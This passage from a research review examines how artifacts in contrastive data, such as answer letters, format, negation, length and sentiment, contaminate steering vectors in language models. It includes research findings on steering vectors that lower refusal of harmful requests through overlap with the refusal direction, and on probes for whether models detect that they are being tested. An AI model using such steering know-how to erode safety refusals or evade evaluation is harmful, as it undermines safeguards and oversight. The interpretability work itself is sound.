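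Studies of unsteered models suggest why the letter appears late. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read the winning answer from two models' activations, then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the winning text but not its new letter. At the answer prompt, in late layers, they could identify the letter but no longer the text's position.

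Replacing the activation along the classifiers' directions also changed the letter the model output only when done near the point of answering. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later assigns it a letter.

Two other studies fit this account. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, reports that an answer's place in the list and its letter can be manipulated separately in many layers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traces the prediction of the answer symbol to attention in a few middle layers, and finds that later layers then raise the symbol's probability. If Gao and colleagues' models work the same way, a vector taken before the model attaches the letter would reflect the chosen answer more than a later vector would, and the letter less.

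### Reading before the answer options

Reading the activation earlier in the prompt could also keep the letter out of the vector. At the end of the scenario, the options have not yet appeared, so the activation cannot encode which letter will stand for which label. Vectors from this position had a letter effect of 0.004, compared with 0.218 for vectors from the usual position.

Reading the vectors early, at the end of the scenario, avoids the letter artifact, but in this experiment it also reduced the meaning effect from 0.017 to 0.007, and the vectors barely changed the answers. Rescaling them to the length of the usual vectors did not help, and neither did adding them at the same position they were read from.

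The information may well be present at the earlier position. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. A classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using the activations over the description.

At the token where the model chooses a letter, urgency was harder to read, and the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive. They tracked only three medical features per layer, so other medical information may have remained. In both Gemma models, over 91% of the direct contribution to the letter scores came from features that responded most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions. An activation from this token therefore seems likely to contain a lot of information about the answer format.

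Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that steering signals are also strongest at the same position. They built vectors for free-text behaviors, such as mentioning dogs or using many emoji, and changed only which activations the vectors came from. Vectors built from activations at the last token before the response had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for vectors built by averaging activations over the tokens of a finished response that showed the behavior.

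This helps explain why Gao and colleagues' early vectors had so little effect. But Ye and colleagues' prompts offered no lettered options, so the model was not about to write a letter when they read the activation. For behaviors that researchers can elicit in free text, dropping the answer list may be better than reading the activation before the list.

### A small part of the vector does nearly all the work

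Gao and colleagues next asked which part of the vector moves the letters. For each training prompt, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase one letter's logit relative to another's. A few such directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, summarized most of the sensitivity across prompts. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the vector splits into a letter-sensitive part and a remainder:

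$$v = UU^\top v + (I - UU^\top)v.$$

They steered with each part separately:

| Part of the vector | Share of squared length | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Letter-sensitive part | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The small part of the vector within the letter-sensitive directions keeps 96.3% of the letter effect, and the remainder keeps 1.0%. This is expected, because Gao and colleagues selected those directions for their influence on the letters. But the vectors had 15.4% of their squared length in these directions, while an arbitrary vector would have well under 1% in so few of the several thousand dimensions. The exact direction matters too, since random vectors of the same length within the letter-sensitive directions had a letter effect of only 0.009.

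The small part's effect extended beyond A, B and C. It kept 95% of the whole vector's identifier effect with X/Y/Z and 83% with 1/2/3, although the effects themselves were smaller.

The two-feature model described earlier measured an artifact by its share of the vector's squared length, but that share can badly understate the artifact's influence on behavior. In this test, the letter-sensitive part was only 15% of the vector by that measure, yet it produced nearly all of the letter effect and most of the small meaning effect. The remainder followed meaning slightly more than letters but had almost no effect on the answers, even when Gao and colleagues scaled it up to the length of the whole vector. Removing the letter-sensitive part therefore did not leave a working norm vector.

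They also built a vector from the letter sensitivities alone, without subtracting any scenarios. When scaled to the same length as the CAA vector, it had almost twice the letter effect (0.417 compared with 0.215), so moving the score toward the old letters doesn't require any information about social norms.

### Other methods and datasets

Gao and colleagues found the same result with a version of inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads instead of to the residual stream. As with CAA, the vectors came from questions with fixed letters. They excluded Llama because the method did not make the target answer more likely even with the original letters. For the other three models, the average letter effect under the new mappings was between 6.3 and 7.3 on the log-likelihood scale, and the average meaning effect was between −3.1 and 1.7. These numbers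 are larger than CAA's, but the two methods use different steering strengths, so the difference is not evidence that inference-time intervention is more prone to the artifact.

The second dataset was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the vector again followed the answer's letter more than its meaning under all five new mappings, by 0.5 to 2.5. But Qwen's vector followed the meaning more under all five, by about 2.0 on average. Better understanding of the task doesn't seem to explain this difference. Qwen was often the most accurate model, but Gemma was also fairly accurate, at about 65%, and its vector followed the letter more than any other model's.

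Social Chemistry 101 is a dataset of everyday actions that people have judged bad, ok or good. Averaged over the models, the meaning effect on this dataset exceeded the letter effect under all five new mappings, by 0.09 to 0.13 on the probability scale. The vectors again came from questions with fixed letters, so a fixed assignment does not always produce a vector that mainly follows the letters.

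The reason this dataset differs is unclear because Gao and colleagues changed several things at once. The pairs did not share a context, the steering strength was 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the vectors came from middle layers (16 instead of 23 for Llama and Mistral, and 20 instead of 31 for Gemma). On the NormBank questions, vectors from about half depth also favored meaning, so the layer could explain much of the reversal. Running Social Chemistry 101 at the later layers would test this.

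Even the NormBank vectors contained some usable meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced the lettered options with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the original vectors raised the log-likelihood of the target word relative to the source word by 2.8. They also favored the target in all 12 combinations of model and vector when the labels were nonsense words such as "wug" and "dax". The vectors seem to follow mainly the letter when the old letters are available as answers, and to follow the meaning more when they are not.

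### What this implies for published vectors

Randomizing the letters avoids the fixed assignment, and Gao and colleagues found that a letter-balanced vector followed the letters less. Tan and colleagues also randomized the letters, but some of their vectors still steered better toward one letter than the other. The factor of four between letter and meaning describes vectors from questions with fixed letters, so it shouldn't be applied to CAA in general.

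Gao and colleagues recreated Rimsky and colleagues' published vectors in two Llama 2 models. They then swapped A and B in the test questions and measured the effect on the target answer again. For hallucination and refusal, the effect after the swap was 0.94 to 1.10 times the original. A gain that came mainly from a preference for one letter would have shrunk or reversed, so the multiple-choice gains from these two vectors probably come from something other than the letter. The test used at most 50 questions per behavior, and the sycophancy vector had no reliable gain even before the swap.

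Multiple-choice scores can mislead for other reasons. In free text, the sycophancy vector made replies more sycophantic, but the refusal vector did not clearly increase refusals.

A vector that follows meaning may favor whichever answer the model already considers more likely, rather than promote the concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* argues that many such vectors do this. Its experiments steered Gemma-3-4B with the average difference between correct and wrong answers, on questions about social bias and safety. The same vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already leaned toward, even when that answer was wrong.

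Amplifying the model's existing preference cannot easily explain the letter effect on NormBank. On the 309 pairs that the models always answered correctly, the preferred letter changed with every new mapping, yet the vectors kept pushing toward the old letters. Amplification could explain part of the meaning effect, since an amplifying vector would also seem to follow meaning wherever the model's preference is correct. Separating amplification from following meaning would require questions on which the unsteered model prefers the wrong label.

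## Do length, sentiment, wording and formatting enter the vector too?

The two sides of a contrastive pair can also differ in length, sentiment, wording and formatting. For each difference, we want to know how much it contributes to the vector and whether that contribution changes what the model writes. Researchers have good measurements for formatting and negation, although most come from methods related to CAA. They have measured how steering affects output length but not where the effect comes from, and they have almost no measurements for sentiment.

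### Formatting and language

Formatting differs between the two sides when they come from different sources, such as a benchmark with lettered options and a collection of chat messages. Information about the formatting can easily reach the last token, because the model needs it to predict whether a letter, a word or a paragraph comes next.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested how much a prompt's format carries over into vectors built from it. They used seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, and presented each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, the same in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5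 models.

Opiełka and colleagues used these prompts to build function vectors, which represent a task that the model has picked up from examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. To find the right heads, they scrambled the examples to remove the relation (pairing "house" with "cold", for instance). They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They used the heads that raised it most.

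Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, even though most of those comparisons were between different relations. So prompt format affected these vectors more than the relation did.

Opiełka and colleagues built concept vectors from heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. In all four models, concept vectors and function vectors shared none of their top five heads. Concept vectors had a similarity of 0.55 within a format, lower than function vectors, so they contain less information about format but still some.

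The steering test used prompts with three antonym examples, two English-to-French translation examples, and a new word. Unsteered models tended to translate the new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

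| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produced the tokens "su" and "dou", which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so the antonym was in the wrong language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that precedes an answer letter, although the prompt had no options.

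These results are for a single word, but the push toward French held across relations in the two larger models, though it was negligible in the two smaller ones. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed toward French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so the vectors seem to carry a general signal for translating or writing in a foreign language.

Opiełka and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice options without letters and had the model answer with a word. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the multiple-choice effect does not come only from the answer letters.

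Concept vectors steer more weakly than function vectors when the formats match. They also do almost nothing when the prompt contains no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a task the model has already recognized.

### Would the format cancel in a CAA vector?

A function vector is a sum of averages with nothing subtracted, so if every antonym prompt is in French, the vector keeps whatever the activations have in common because of the French. In CAA, a language or layout shared by both sides of the contrast should mostly cancel. The important difference is this subtraction, not the use of attention heads. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), inference-time intervention also works on attention heads, but it uses the mean difference between true and false answers.

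The function-vector results show that activations strongly encode format and that this information can change the output, but not that a CAA vector contains the format of its prompts when both sides of the contrast use the same format.

Subtraction could still leave a problem if the model represents the behavior itself differently in each format. Opiełka and colleagues favor the view that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym", because vectors for the same relation in different formats are nearly perpendicular.

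Two function vectors for the same relation in different formats can be nearly perpendicular even if their relation parts are identical. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a format part $F$ and a relation part $C$, and all of these parts are at right angles to one another. Two vectors with the same format but different relations then have a cosine of $\lVert F \rVert^2$. If that is 0.90, $\lVert C \rVert^2$ is 0.10, which is also the cosine between two vectors with the same relation but different formats. Subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector within each format would remove $F$, and the results could then be compared across formats.

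Some evidence suggests that function vectors are also tied to particular output words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept a task the same but changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect remained tied to the old ones, similar to what Gao and colleagues found with answer letters.

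### When format differs between the two sides

The best measurement for a contrast whose two sides differ in format comes from research on whether models can tell they are being tested. Researchers typically train a classifier to separate the activations for benchmark questions from those for ordinary chat messages. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) asked whether such a classifier detects the test or only the layout of a test question.

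The benchmark questions came from three collections of general knowledge, science and mathematics problems. The chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. Devbunova trained a classifier on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B and then had another model rewrite the chat messages as benchmark questions. For a second classifier, Devbunova added rewritten chat messages and casually worded evaluation prompts to the training data, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each classifier labeled a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24.

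| Prompts | Format differs between the sides | Format balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0% | 0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0% | 100% |

The first classifier followed the layout almost perfectly. Length cannot explain this, because Devbunova matched the training groups for length. Before matching, the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message 113. Formal language does not explain it either, because the classifier labeled about 0% of the chat messages as evaluations when they were rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged.

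The balanced classifier's success is harder to interpret because all the casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue benchmark. The classifier may have learned to recognize that benchmark instead of the idea of being tested.

Devbunova trained logistic regression classifiers and did not steer with them. But a mean-difference vector from the same two groups would contain the full format difference, because the benchmark layout appears in every example on one side and in almost none on the other. Only a steering experiment can show how strongly that difference would change the model's behavior.

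### Wording and negation

Wording often differs between the sides because the behavior has its own vocabulary. Refusals contain "cannot" and "not" far more often than helpful answers. Negation is the best-studied case because of research on truth directions, which separate a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on true and false affirmative statements could fail on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this failure with two directions. A general direction, $t_G$, separates true from false statements of either form. A second direction, $t_P$, also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

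Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. In simplified form, the activation is

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is what all the statements share. Subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones gives

$$v_{\text{affirmative}} = 2(t_G + t_P), \qquad v_{\text{negated}} = 2(t_G - t_P).$$

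This problem has the same form as the answer-letter problem, with $t_G$ in place of $T$ and $t_P$ in place of $L$. The vectors from affirmative and negated statements have dot product $4(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2)$, so they point in broadly the same direction only if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If $t_P$ is longer, the vector from affirmative statements scores false negated statements higher on average than true ones.

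A plausible candidate for the spurious feature here is whether the things named in the sentence belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both name a city and its own country. Affirmative statements with a matching pair are always true, so affirmative data cannot separate matching from truth, but negating such a statement makes it false. The spurious feature is not negation itself, since affirmative data contain no negation on either side.

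Bürger and colleagues trained on both forms and used the general direction to detect lies. Their classifier reached 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more complex, realistic ones, beating an earlier approach by 12% and 11% respectively.

Later work found that the problem depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. One of their four methods was the mean difference. They used a lenient standard, counting a classifier as successful if it did better than chance on the negated statements.

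Of the six topics, none passed in Llama 2 7B, four passed in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. From Llama 2 13B chat onward, the choice of method made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They also found that the results depended on topic. In Llama 2 7B, true and false statements separated clearly only when they were about translating Spanish words into English.

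Part of that pattern may come from the choice of layer, since Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the test at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier's score is based on how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means it always ranks the false statement higher.

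Classifiers trained on affirmative statements scored close to 0 on negated ones from layer 4 to layer 10, but transferred well by the middle layers. The relative sizes of the two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one.

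This matches the dot product, which predicts a reversal where $t_P$ dominates and agreement where $t_G$ does. The result also complicates the advice to read vectors from earlier layers to avoid the answer letter. Very early layers are the worst place to read a truth vector, because the model seems not to have combined the facts with the negation yet. The best depth depends on which spurious feature the researcher wants to avoid.

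Other changes in wording matter. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and found that the truth direction changed. Classifiers trained without the question did not transfer well to activations recorded with it. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same closing phrase to every conversation improved the transfer considerably, perhaps because the last token then always had the same immediate context.

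In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that the general direction could be a combination of other features. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. Its classifiers transferred well across five types of truth and most honesty benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on lies that a model told in order to agree with the user, and did about as badly when the user expected a false answer. A classifier trained on all the types together worked well, so the usual training data seem to capture only part of the general direction.

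All of these experiments detect truth, and none of them steers a model. Their findings about what a vector contains apply directly to CAA, because the same vector can serve as both a mean-difference classifier and a steering vector. Their error rates are weak evidence of how a steered model would behave.

### Length

The two sides of a contrastive pair often differ in length. For example, refusals are shorter than answers, and thorough replies are longer than careless ones. When CAA uses answer letters, the two prompts are equally long, but the activation at the letter could still reflect the length of the chosen option or of the explanation the model is about to write.

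Length can affect the vector in more ways when the examples are free text. If researchers read the activation at the last token of each reply, that token comes later in the text on the side with longer replies. If they average over the whole reply, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* does with replies from an aligned and a malicious version of the model, the longer side's average includes more late positions. Whether either difference matters in practice is unknown.

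Activations seem to contain information about length. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) identified features that activated only when the prompt asked for a set number of sentences. Researchers can also deliberately capture something close to length with a mean difference. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes several methods that subtract activations for verbose reasoning from those for concise reasoning and use the result to shorten a model's reasoning. But verbose reasoning also contains more second thoughts and changes of approach, so such a vector may encode more than length.

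Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of output length under steering, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built mean-difference vectors from prompts that express or suppress each of 67 behaviors, and steered three models with the vectors that worked, 47 to 52 per model. They sampled replies to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors.

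One axis accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. It ran from short, punchy replies to replies with more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step help. How far a vector moved replies along this axis correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with how much the vector changed their length.

The scoring model could have created this pattern by giving higher marks to longer replies. But Ong and colleagues found that length alone explained only 11% to 19% of the variance in the effects, depending on the model. After they adjusted the scores for length, the main pattern became slightly more dominant. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explained no more than 10% of the variance. Steering therefore changes how much the model elaborates, and extra words are only part of that change.

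Random vectors hardly moved the scores, so the change depends on the direction of the vector, but the cause of the change is less clear. For a vector that promotes minimal answers, brevity is the target behavior. For one that promotes clear explanations of policies, longer replies could be an artifact of extraction prompts that invite longer answers on one side of the contrast. Clear explanations may also take more words, or many different vectors may activate the same general tendency to elaborate. Separating these explanations would require comparing vectors for the same behavior from prompts with and without a difference in length, which Ong and colleagues do not do.

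Some researchers match their pairs for length in advance. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built vectors for the Big Five personality traits from 200 sentence pairs per trait, matching the two sentences of each pair for length, topic and syntax. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that length would otherwise have affected the vectors. Testing that would require building a second set of vectors from unmatched pairs and comparing the two sets on the same prompts. No one appears to have published this comparison with only the length changed.

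### Sentiment and tone

Sentiment is probably the easiest of these features to introduce by accident, because people tend to describe desirable behavior in pleasant words and undesirable behavior in unpleasant ones. For example, the description of high conscientiousness in Li and colleagues' prompts is "organized, thorough, efficient", while the description of low conscientiousness includes "careless", "negligent" and "sloppy". Contrast pairs written this way would differ in how favorable they sound as well as in conscientiousness, and matching them for length, topic and syntax would not remove that difference.

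The activation at the last token could reflect the tone of the preceding text or of what the model is about to write, since a refusal often begins with an apology. An average over a finished reply would include the tone of every sentence.

No published experiment seems to compare vectors from pairs matched for sentiment with vectors from unmatched pairs, or to measure how much a vector for an unrelated behavior changes the sentiment of a model's replies when it comes from data unbalanced for sentiment. Devbunova's academic rewrites are the closest test, and they had no effect. But they changed formality rather than sentiment, and the classifier could rely on an obvious difference in layout. A vector from data with the same layout on both sides might be more sensitive to tone.

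Sentiment is also harder to balance than length. A researcher could separate sentiment from conscientiousness by writing favorable and unfavorable descriptions of both tidy and untidy people. But Li and colleagues describe agreeableness with words such as "sympathetic", "kind" and "warm", and a pleasant tone is part of what that trait means, so the same doubt arises as with politeness in sycophancy data.

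## Do these artifacts cause the unwanted changes in other behaviors?

In the clearest published case, an artifact very probably caused the unwanted change. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos built a vector to make a model detect contradictions. It also made the model label valid inferences as contradictions, apparently because it mostly pushed the model toward the word "contradiction". For most other reported changes, researchers have not ruled out that the model represents the target behavior and the changed one in related ways, or that any vector of that size disrupts the model.

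### Three explanations and what each predicts

Let $B$ be the model's score on a behavior that the vector was not meant to change, and let $g$ be the direction in activation space that raises $B$ fastest. For a modest steering strength $\alpha$, the change in $B$ is roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, g \cdot v_{\text{artifact}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v,$$

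where $H$ describes how the effect curves as the push grows. The first term is large if the model itself links the two behaviors, the second if the data put an artifact into the vector. The third stands for general disturbance, which depends on the size of the push and has the same sign whether we add the vector or subtract it.

| Explanation | Data without the spurious feature | Opposite sign of steering | Average of many random vectors |
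|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact of the data | shift disappears | shift reverses | no shift |
| Shared direction in the model | shift remains | shift reverses | no shift |
| General disturbance | shift remains | shift keeps its sign | similar shift |

The last column refers to an average because a single random vector can have a sizable effect by chance. All three causes can act at once, and the approximation fails when steering is strong. Still, the table shows which experiments could separate the causes. Only changing the data can distinguish an artifact from a link inside the model.

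### A repair that was mostly a label

Yuan and Vlachos asked models whether a premise entails or contradicts a statement. Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time. In a set of 16,384 questions, it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. For instance, it answered that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". It was right more than 99% of the time when entailment was the correct answer, as when the premise was "Alice is a friend of Bob" and the statement was "Bob is a friend of Alice".

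The vector used to repair the failure was the average activation for successful answers minus the average for failed ones, taken at layer 13 of 16. It was rescaled and added while the model wrote its reply. When the vector was used only on the kinds of question the model had failed, the model got all of them right. Its answers to the other questions could not have changed, because it was not steered on them.

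Their test, called cross-rule transfer, removes that protection:

1. Find kinds of question that the unsteered model answers correctly at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the vector on those questions as well.
3. Measure the new accuracy and count the errors that use the label the vector promotes.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy falls and most errors use the promoted label, classify it as a label bias.

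The test questions must allow the same answers as the questions the model failed. A trivia quiz would not reveal the problem because "contradiction" is never a possible answer.

On 500 entailment questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Every error was a false "contradiction" answer, and these rose from 2 to 298. When Yuan and Vlachos repeated the procedure with MNLI, whose sentences are more natural, accuracy on questions the model had handled well also fell, to 35.4%.

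A control experiment left the activations alone and added a constant to the logits of the labels, large enough to match the shift from steering. On three further reasoning tests, this gave exactly the same accuracies as the vector (50%, 29% and 46%). The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama's answer to every question in these tests was "entailment" before steering and "contradiction" afterward. Any intervention that flipped all the answers would have produced the same scores. On one of the tests, accuracy stayed at 50% even though every answer changed.

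Adding the vector only at the token where the model writes its label corrected every missed contradiction, but adding it only while the model wrote out its reasoning corrected none. A vector that improved the reasoning should have helped in the second case.

A vector can act as a label bias because the model computes its logits from the final activation $h$ as $hW_U$, where $W_U$ has one column per token. Adding $\alpha v$ near the end of the model shifts the logits by about $\alpha v W_U$. If $v$ points along the difference between the columns for "contradiction" and "entailment", steering amounts to adding a constant to one label's score. Yuan and Vlachos describe their vector as nearly parallel to that difference, but they don't report the cosine similarity and leave the measurement to future work.

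### How the label got into the vector

On contradiction questions, a successful answer is always the word "contradiction" and a failed one is always "entailment". Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. The effect of success cannot be separated from the effect of the answer word in this data, just as the two features cannot be separated in the two-feature model when every target answer is at A.

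The source of the successes is less clear, because the unsteered model had no successes on contradiction questions. Yuan and Vlachos say in the main text that almost all the successes were entailment questions and almost all the failures were contradictions. In an appendix, they say that both groups contained 100 contradiction questions and that the successes were "few-shot" instances, which presumably means that the prompt included solved examples.

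The appendix account fits the results better. If the successes end in "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", the difference between them should push the model toward "contradiction", as it did. Under the main-text account, the model wrote "entailment" in both groups, so the vector would contrast two kinds of question instead of two labels. But if the appendix account is right, the dataset has another spurious feature, because solved examples would appear in only one group.

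The effect of steering strength is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without ruining the entailment answers. But the reported results show 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. An appendix suggests that the 100% figures cover only contradictions, but the unsteered figure in the same column, 69.6%, must cover both contradictions and entailments.

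If the 100% figures also cover both kinds of question, weaker steering would have done no harm. Even then, the figures would not prove that steering repaired the model's reasoning, because a constant bias can correct a model whose scores already separate the two kinds of question but whose threshold is in the wrong place.

Qwen-3.5-9B moved in the opposite direction. Without steering, it often answered "contradiction" wrongly and got only 45.2% of the entailment questions right, so it did not qualify for the test. Its own vector pushed it toward "entailment", which cut false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raised accuracy to 74.2%. On one of the further tests, the same push lowered accuracy from 78% to 22%. A label preference explains the opposite shifts in the two models more easily than an improvement in logic does.

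Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by label but report no results for a vector built that way, so they haven't shown that removing the confound removes the damage. Still, the jump in one particular wrong answer and the dependence on the label token make the artifact by far the most likely cause.

Other demonstrated artifacts provide less direct evidence about off-target behavior. The letter effect that Gao and colleagues measured interfered with the task the vector was meant for. Xenos and colleagues measured how a topic skew weakened the target concept, but did not measure whether it changed anything else.

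### An overlap with refusal

Refusal is an especially important off-target behavior because developers rely on it for safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added CAA vectors for nine other behaviors to six models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some vectors increased compliance and others reduced it, in some conditions by tens of percentage points. Reversing the sign of steering roughly reversed these changes, which is evidence against general disruption of the model as the main cause.

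The best predictor was the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the main analysis, this cosine explained at least 85% of the variation among vectors in five of the six models. Vectors pointing along the refusal direction made the models comply less. In the Qwen models, one such vector also increased refusals of harmless requests.

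Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the new vector was

$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Removing the vectors' overlap with refusal shrank the average safety change by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap caused the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may occupy several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component. The overlap could also reflect something broader that the vectors share with refusal, such as a general readiness to say yes.

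They did not test whether the overlap comes from the data or the model, and both are plausible. The sycophancy vector points away from refusal and makes models more compliant, perhaps because its data do not separate sycophancy from agreeing in general.

The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points toward refusal. A safety-trained model may represent that opinion as objectionable, much as it represents a harmful request. If so, balancing answer letters or lengths would not remove the overlap with refusal. Building each vector from several datasets with different incidental features would show how much of the overlap remains.

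The audit also lacks a random-vector control. Li and colleagues report that general abilities hardly changed, which would be further evidence against disturbance. But each of the four Qwen models has the same reported score on one knowledge quiz, to the first decimal, with and without steering, so the steering may not have been active in that test.

### Separating the data from the model

The closest study to the missing test is on speech. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time, toward four emotions. Each vector was the average activation for recordings of one emotion minus the average for neutral recordings. The surprise vector produced speech that an emotion classifier gave a 46% probability of being happy and only a 14% probability of being surprised. The probability of happiness was 18% for unsteered speech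 and between 16% and 24% with four random vectors of the same length, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction cannot explain the shift.

Kuli then compared vectors built from the same ten speakers with vectors built from two separate halves of the group. About a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared when the speakers differed, so that third came from voices the datasets had in common. Across different speakers, the vectors for anger and surprise still had a cosine of 0.60, almost as high as the 0.65 between two vectors for anger.

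Some of the remaining overlap may arise because every vector subtracts the same kind of neutral speech, rather than from a link between emotions inside the model. If the average activations for anger, surprise and neutral speech are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the vectors from neutral to anger and from neutral to surprise meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. A shared comparison group can therefore make vectors overlap even when the target concepts have nothing special in common. This does not always happen, since the vector for sadness had little overlap with the other three.

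Overlap between vectors does not reliably predict off-target shifts either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) built CAA vectors for seven behaviors in four models, then steered one behavior at a time while measuring the others. The cosine between two vectors predicted the shift only modestly better than chance. The safety audit found a much stronger relationship, but that may be specific to refusal.

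### How much would a random push do?

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used random vectors to check how much of a change in sycophancy came from the steering direction. They compared a CAA vector for sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had built without sycophancy data.

The test used 300 questions in which the user states a philosophical view, with the options shown in both orders. The score is the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's view minus that of the other answer. The table gives the unsteered score and the change each vector causes. For the random vectors, it also gives the standard deviation across ten vectors.

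| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| CAA vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Random vectors, subtracted at the same strength | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Random vectors, added at the same strength | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |

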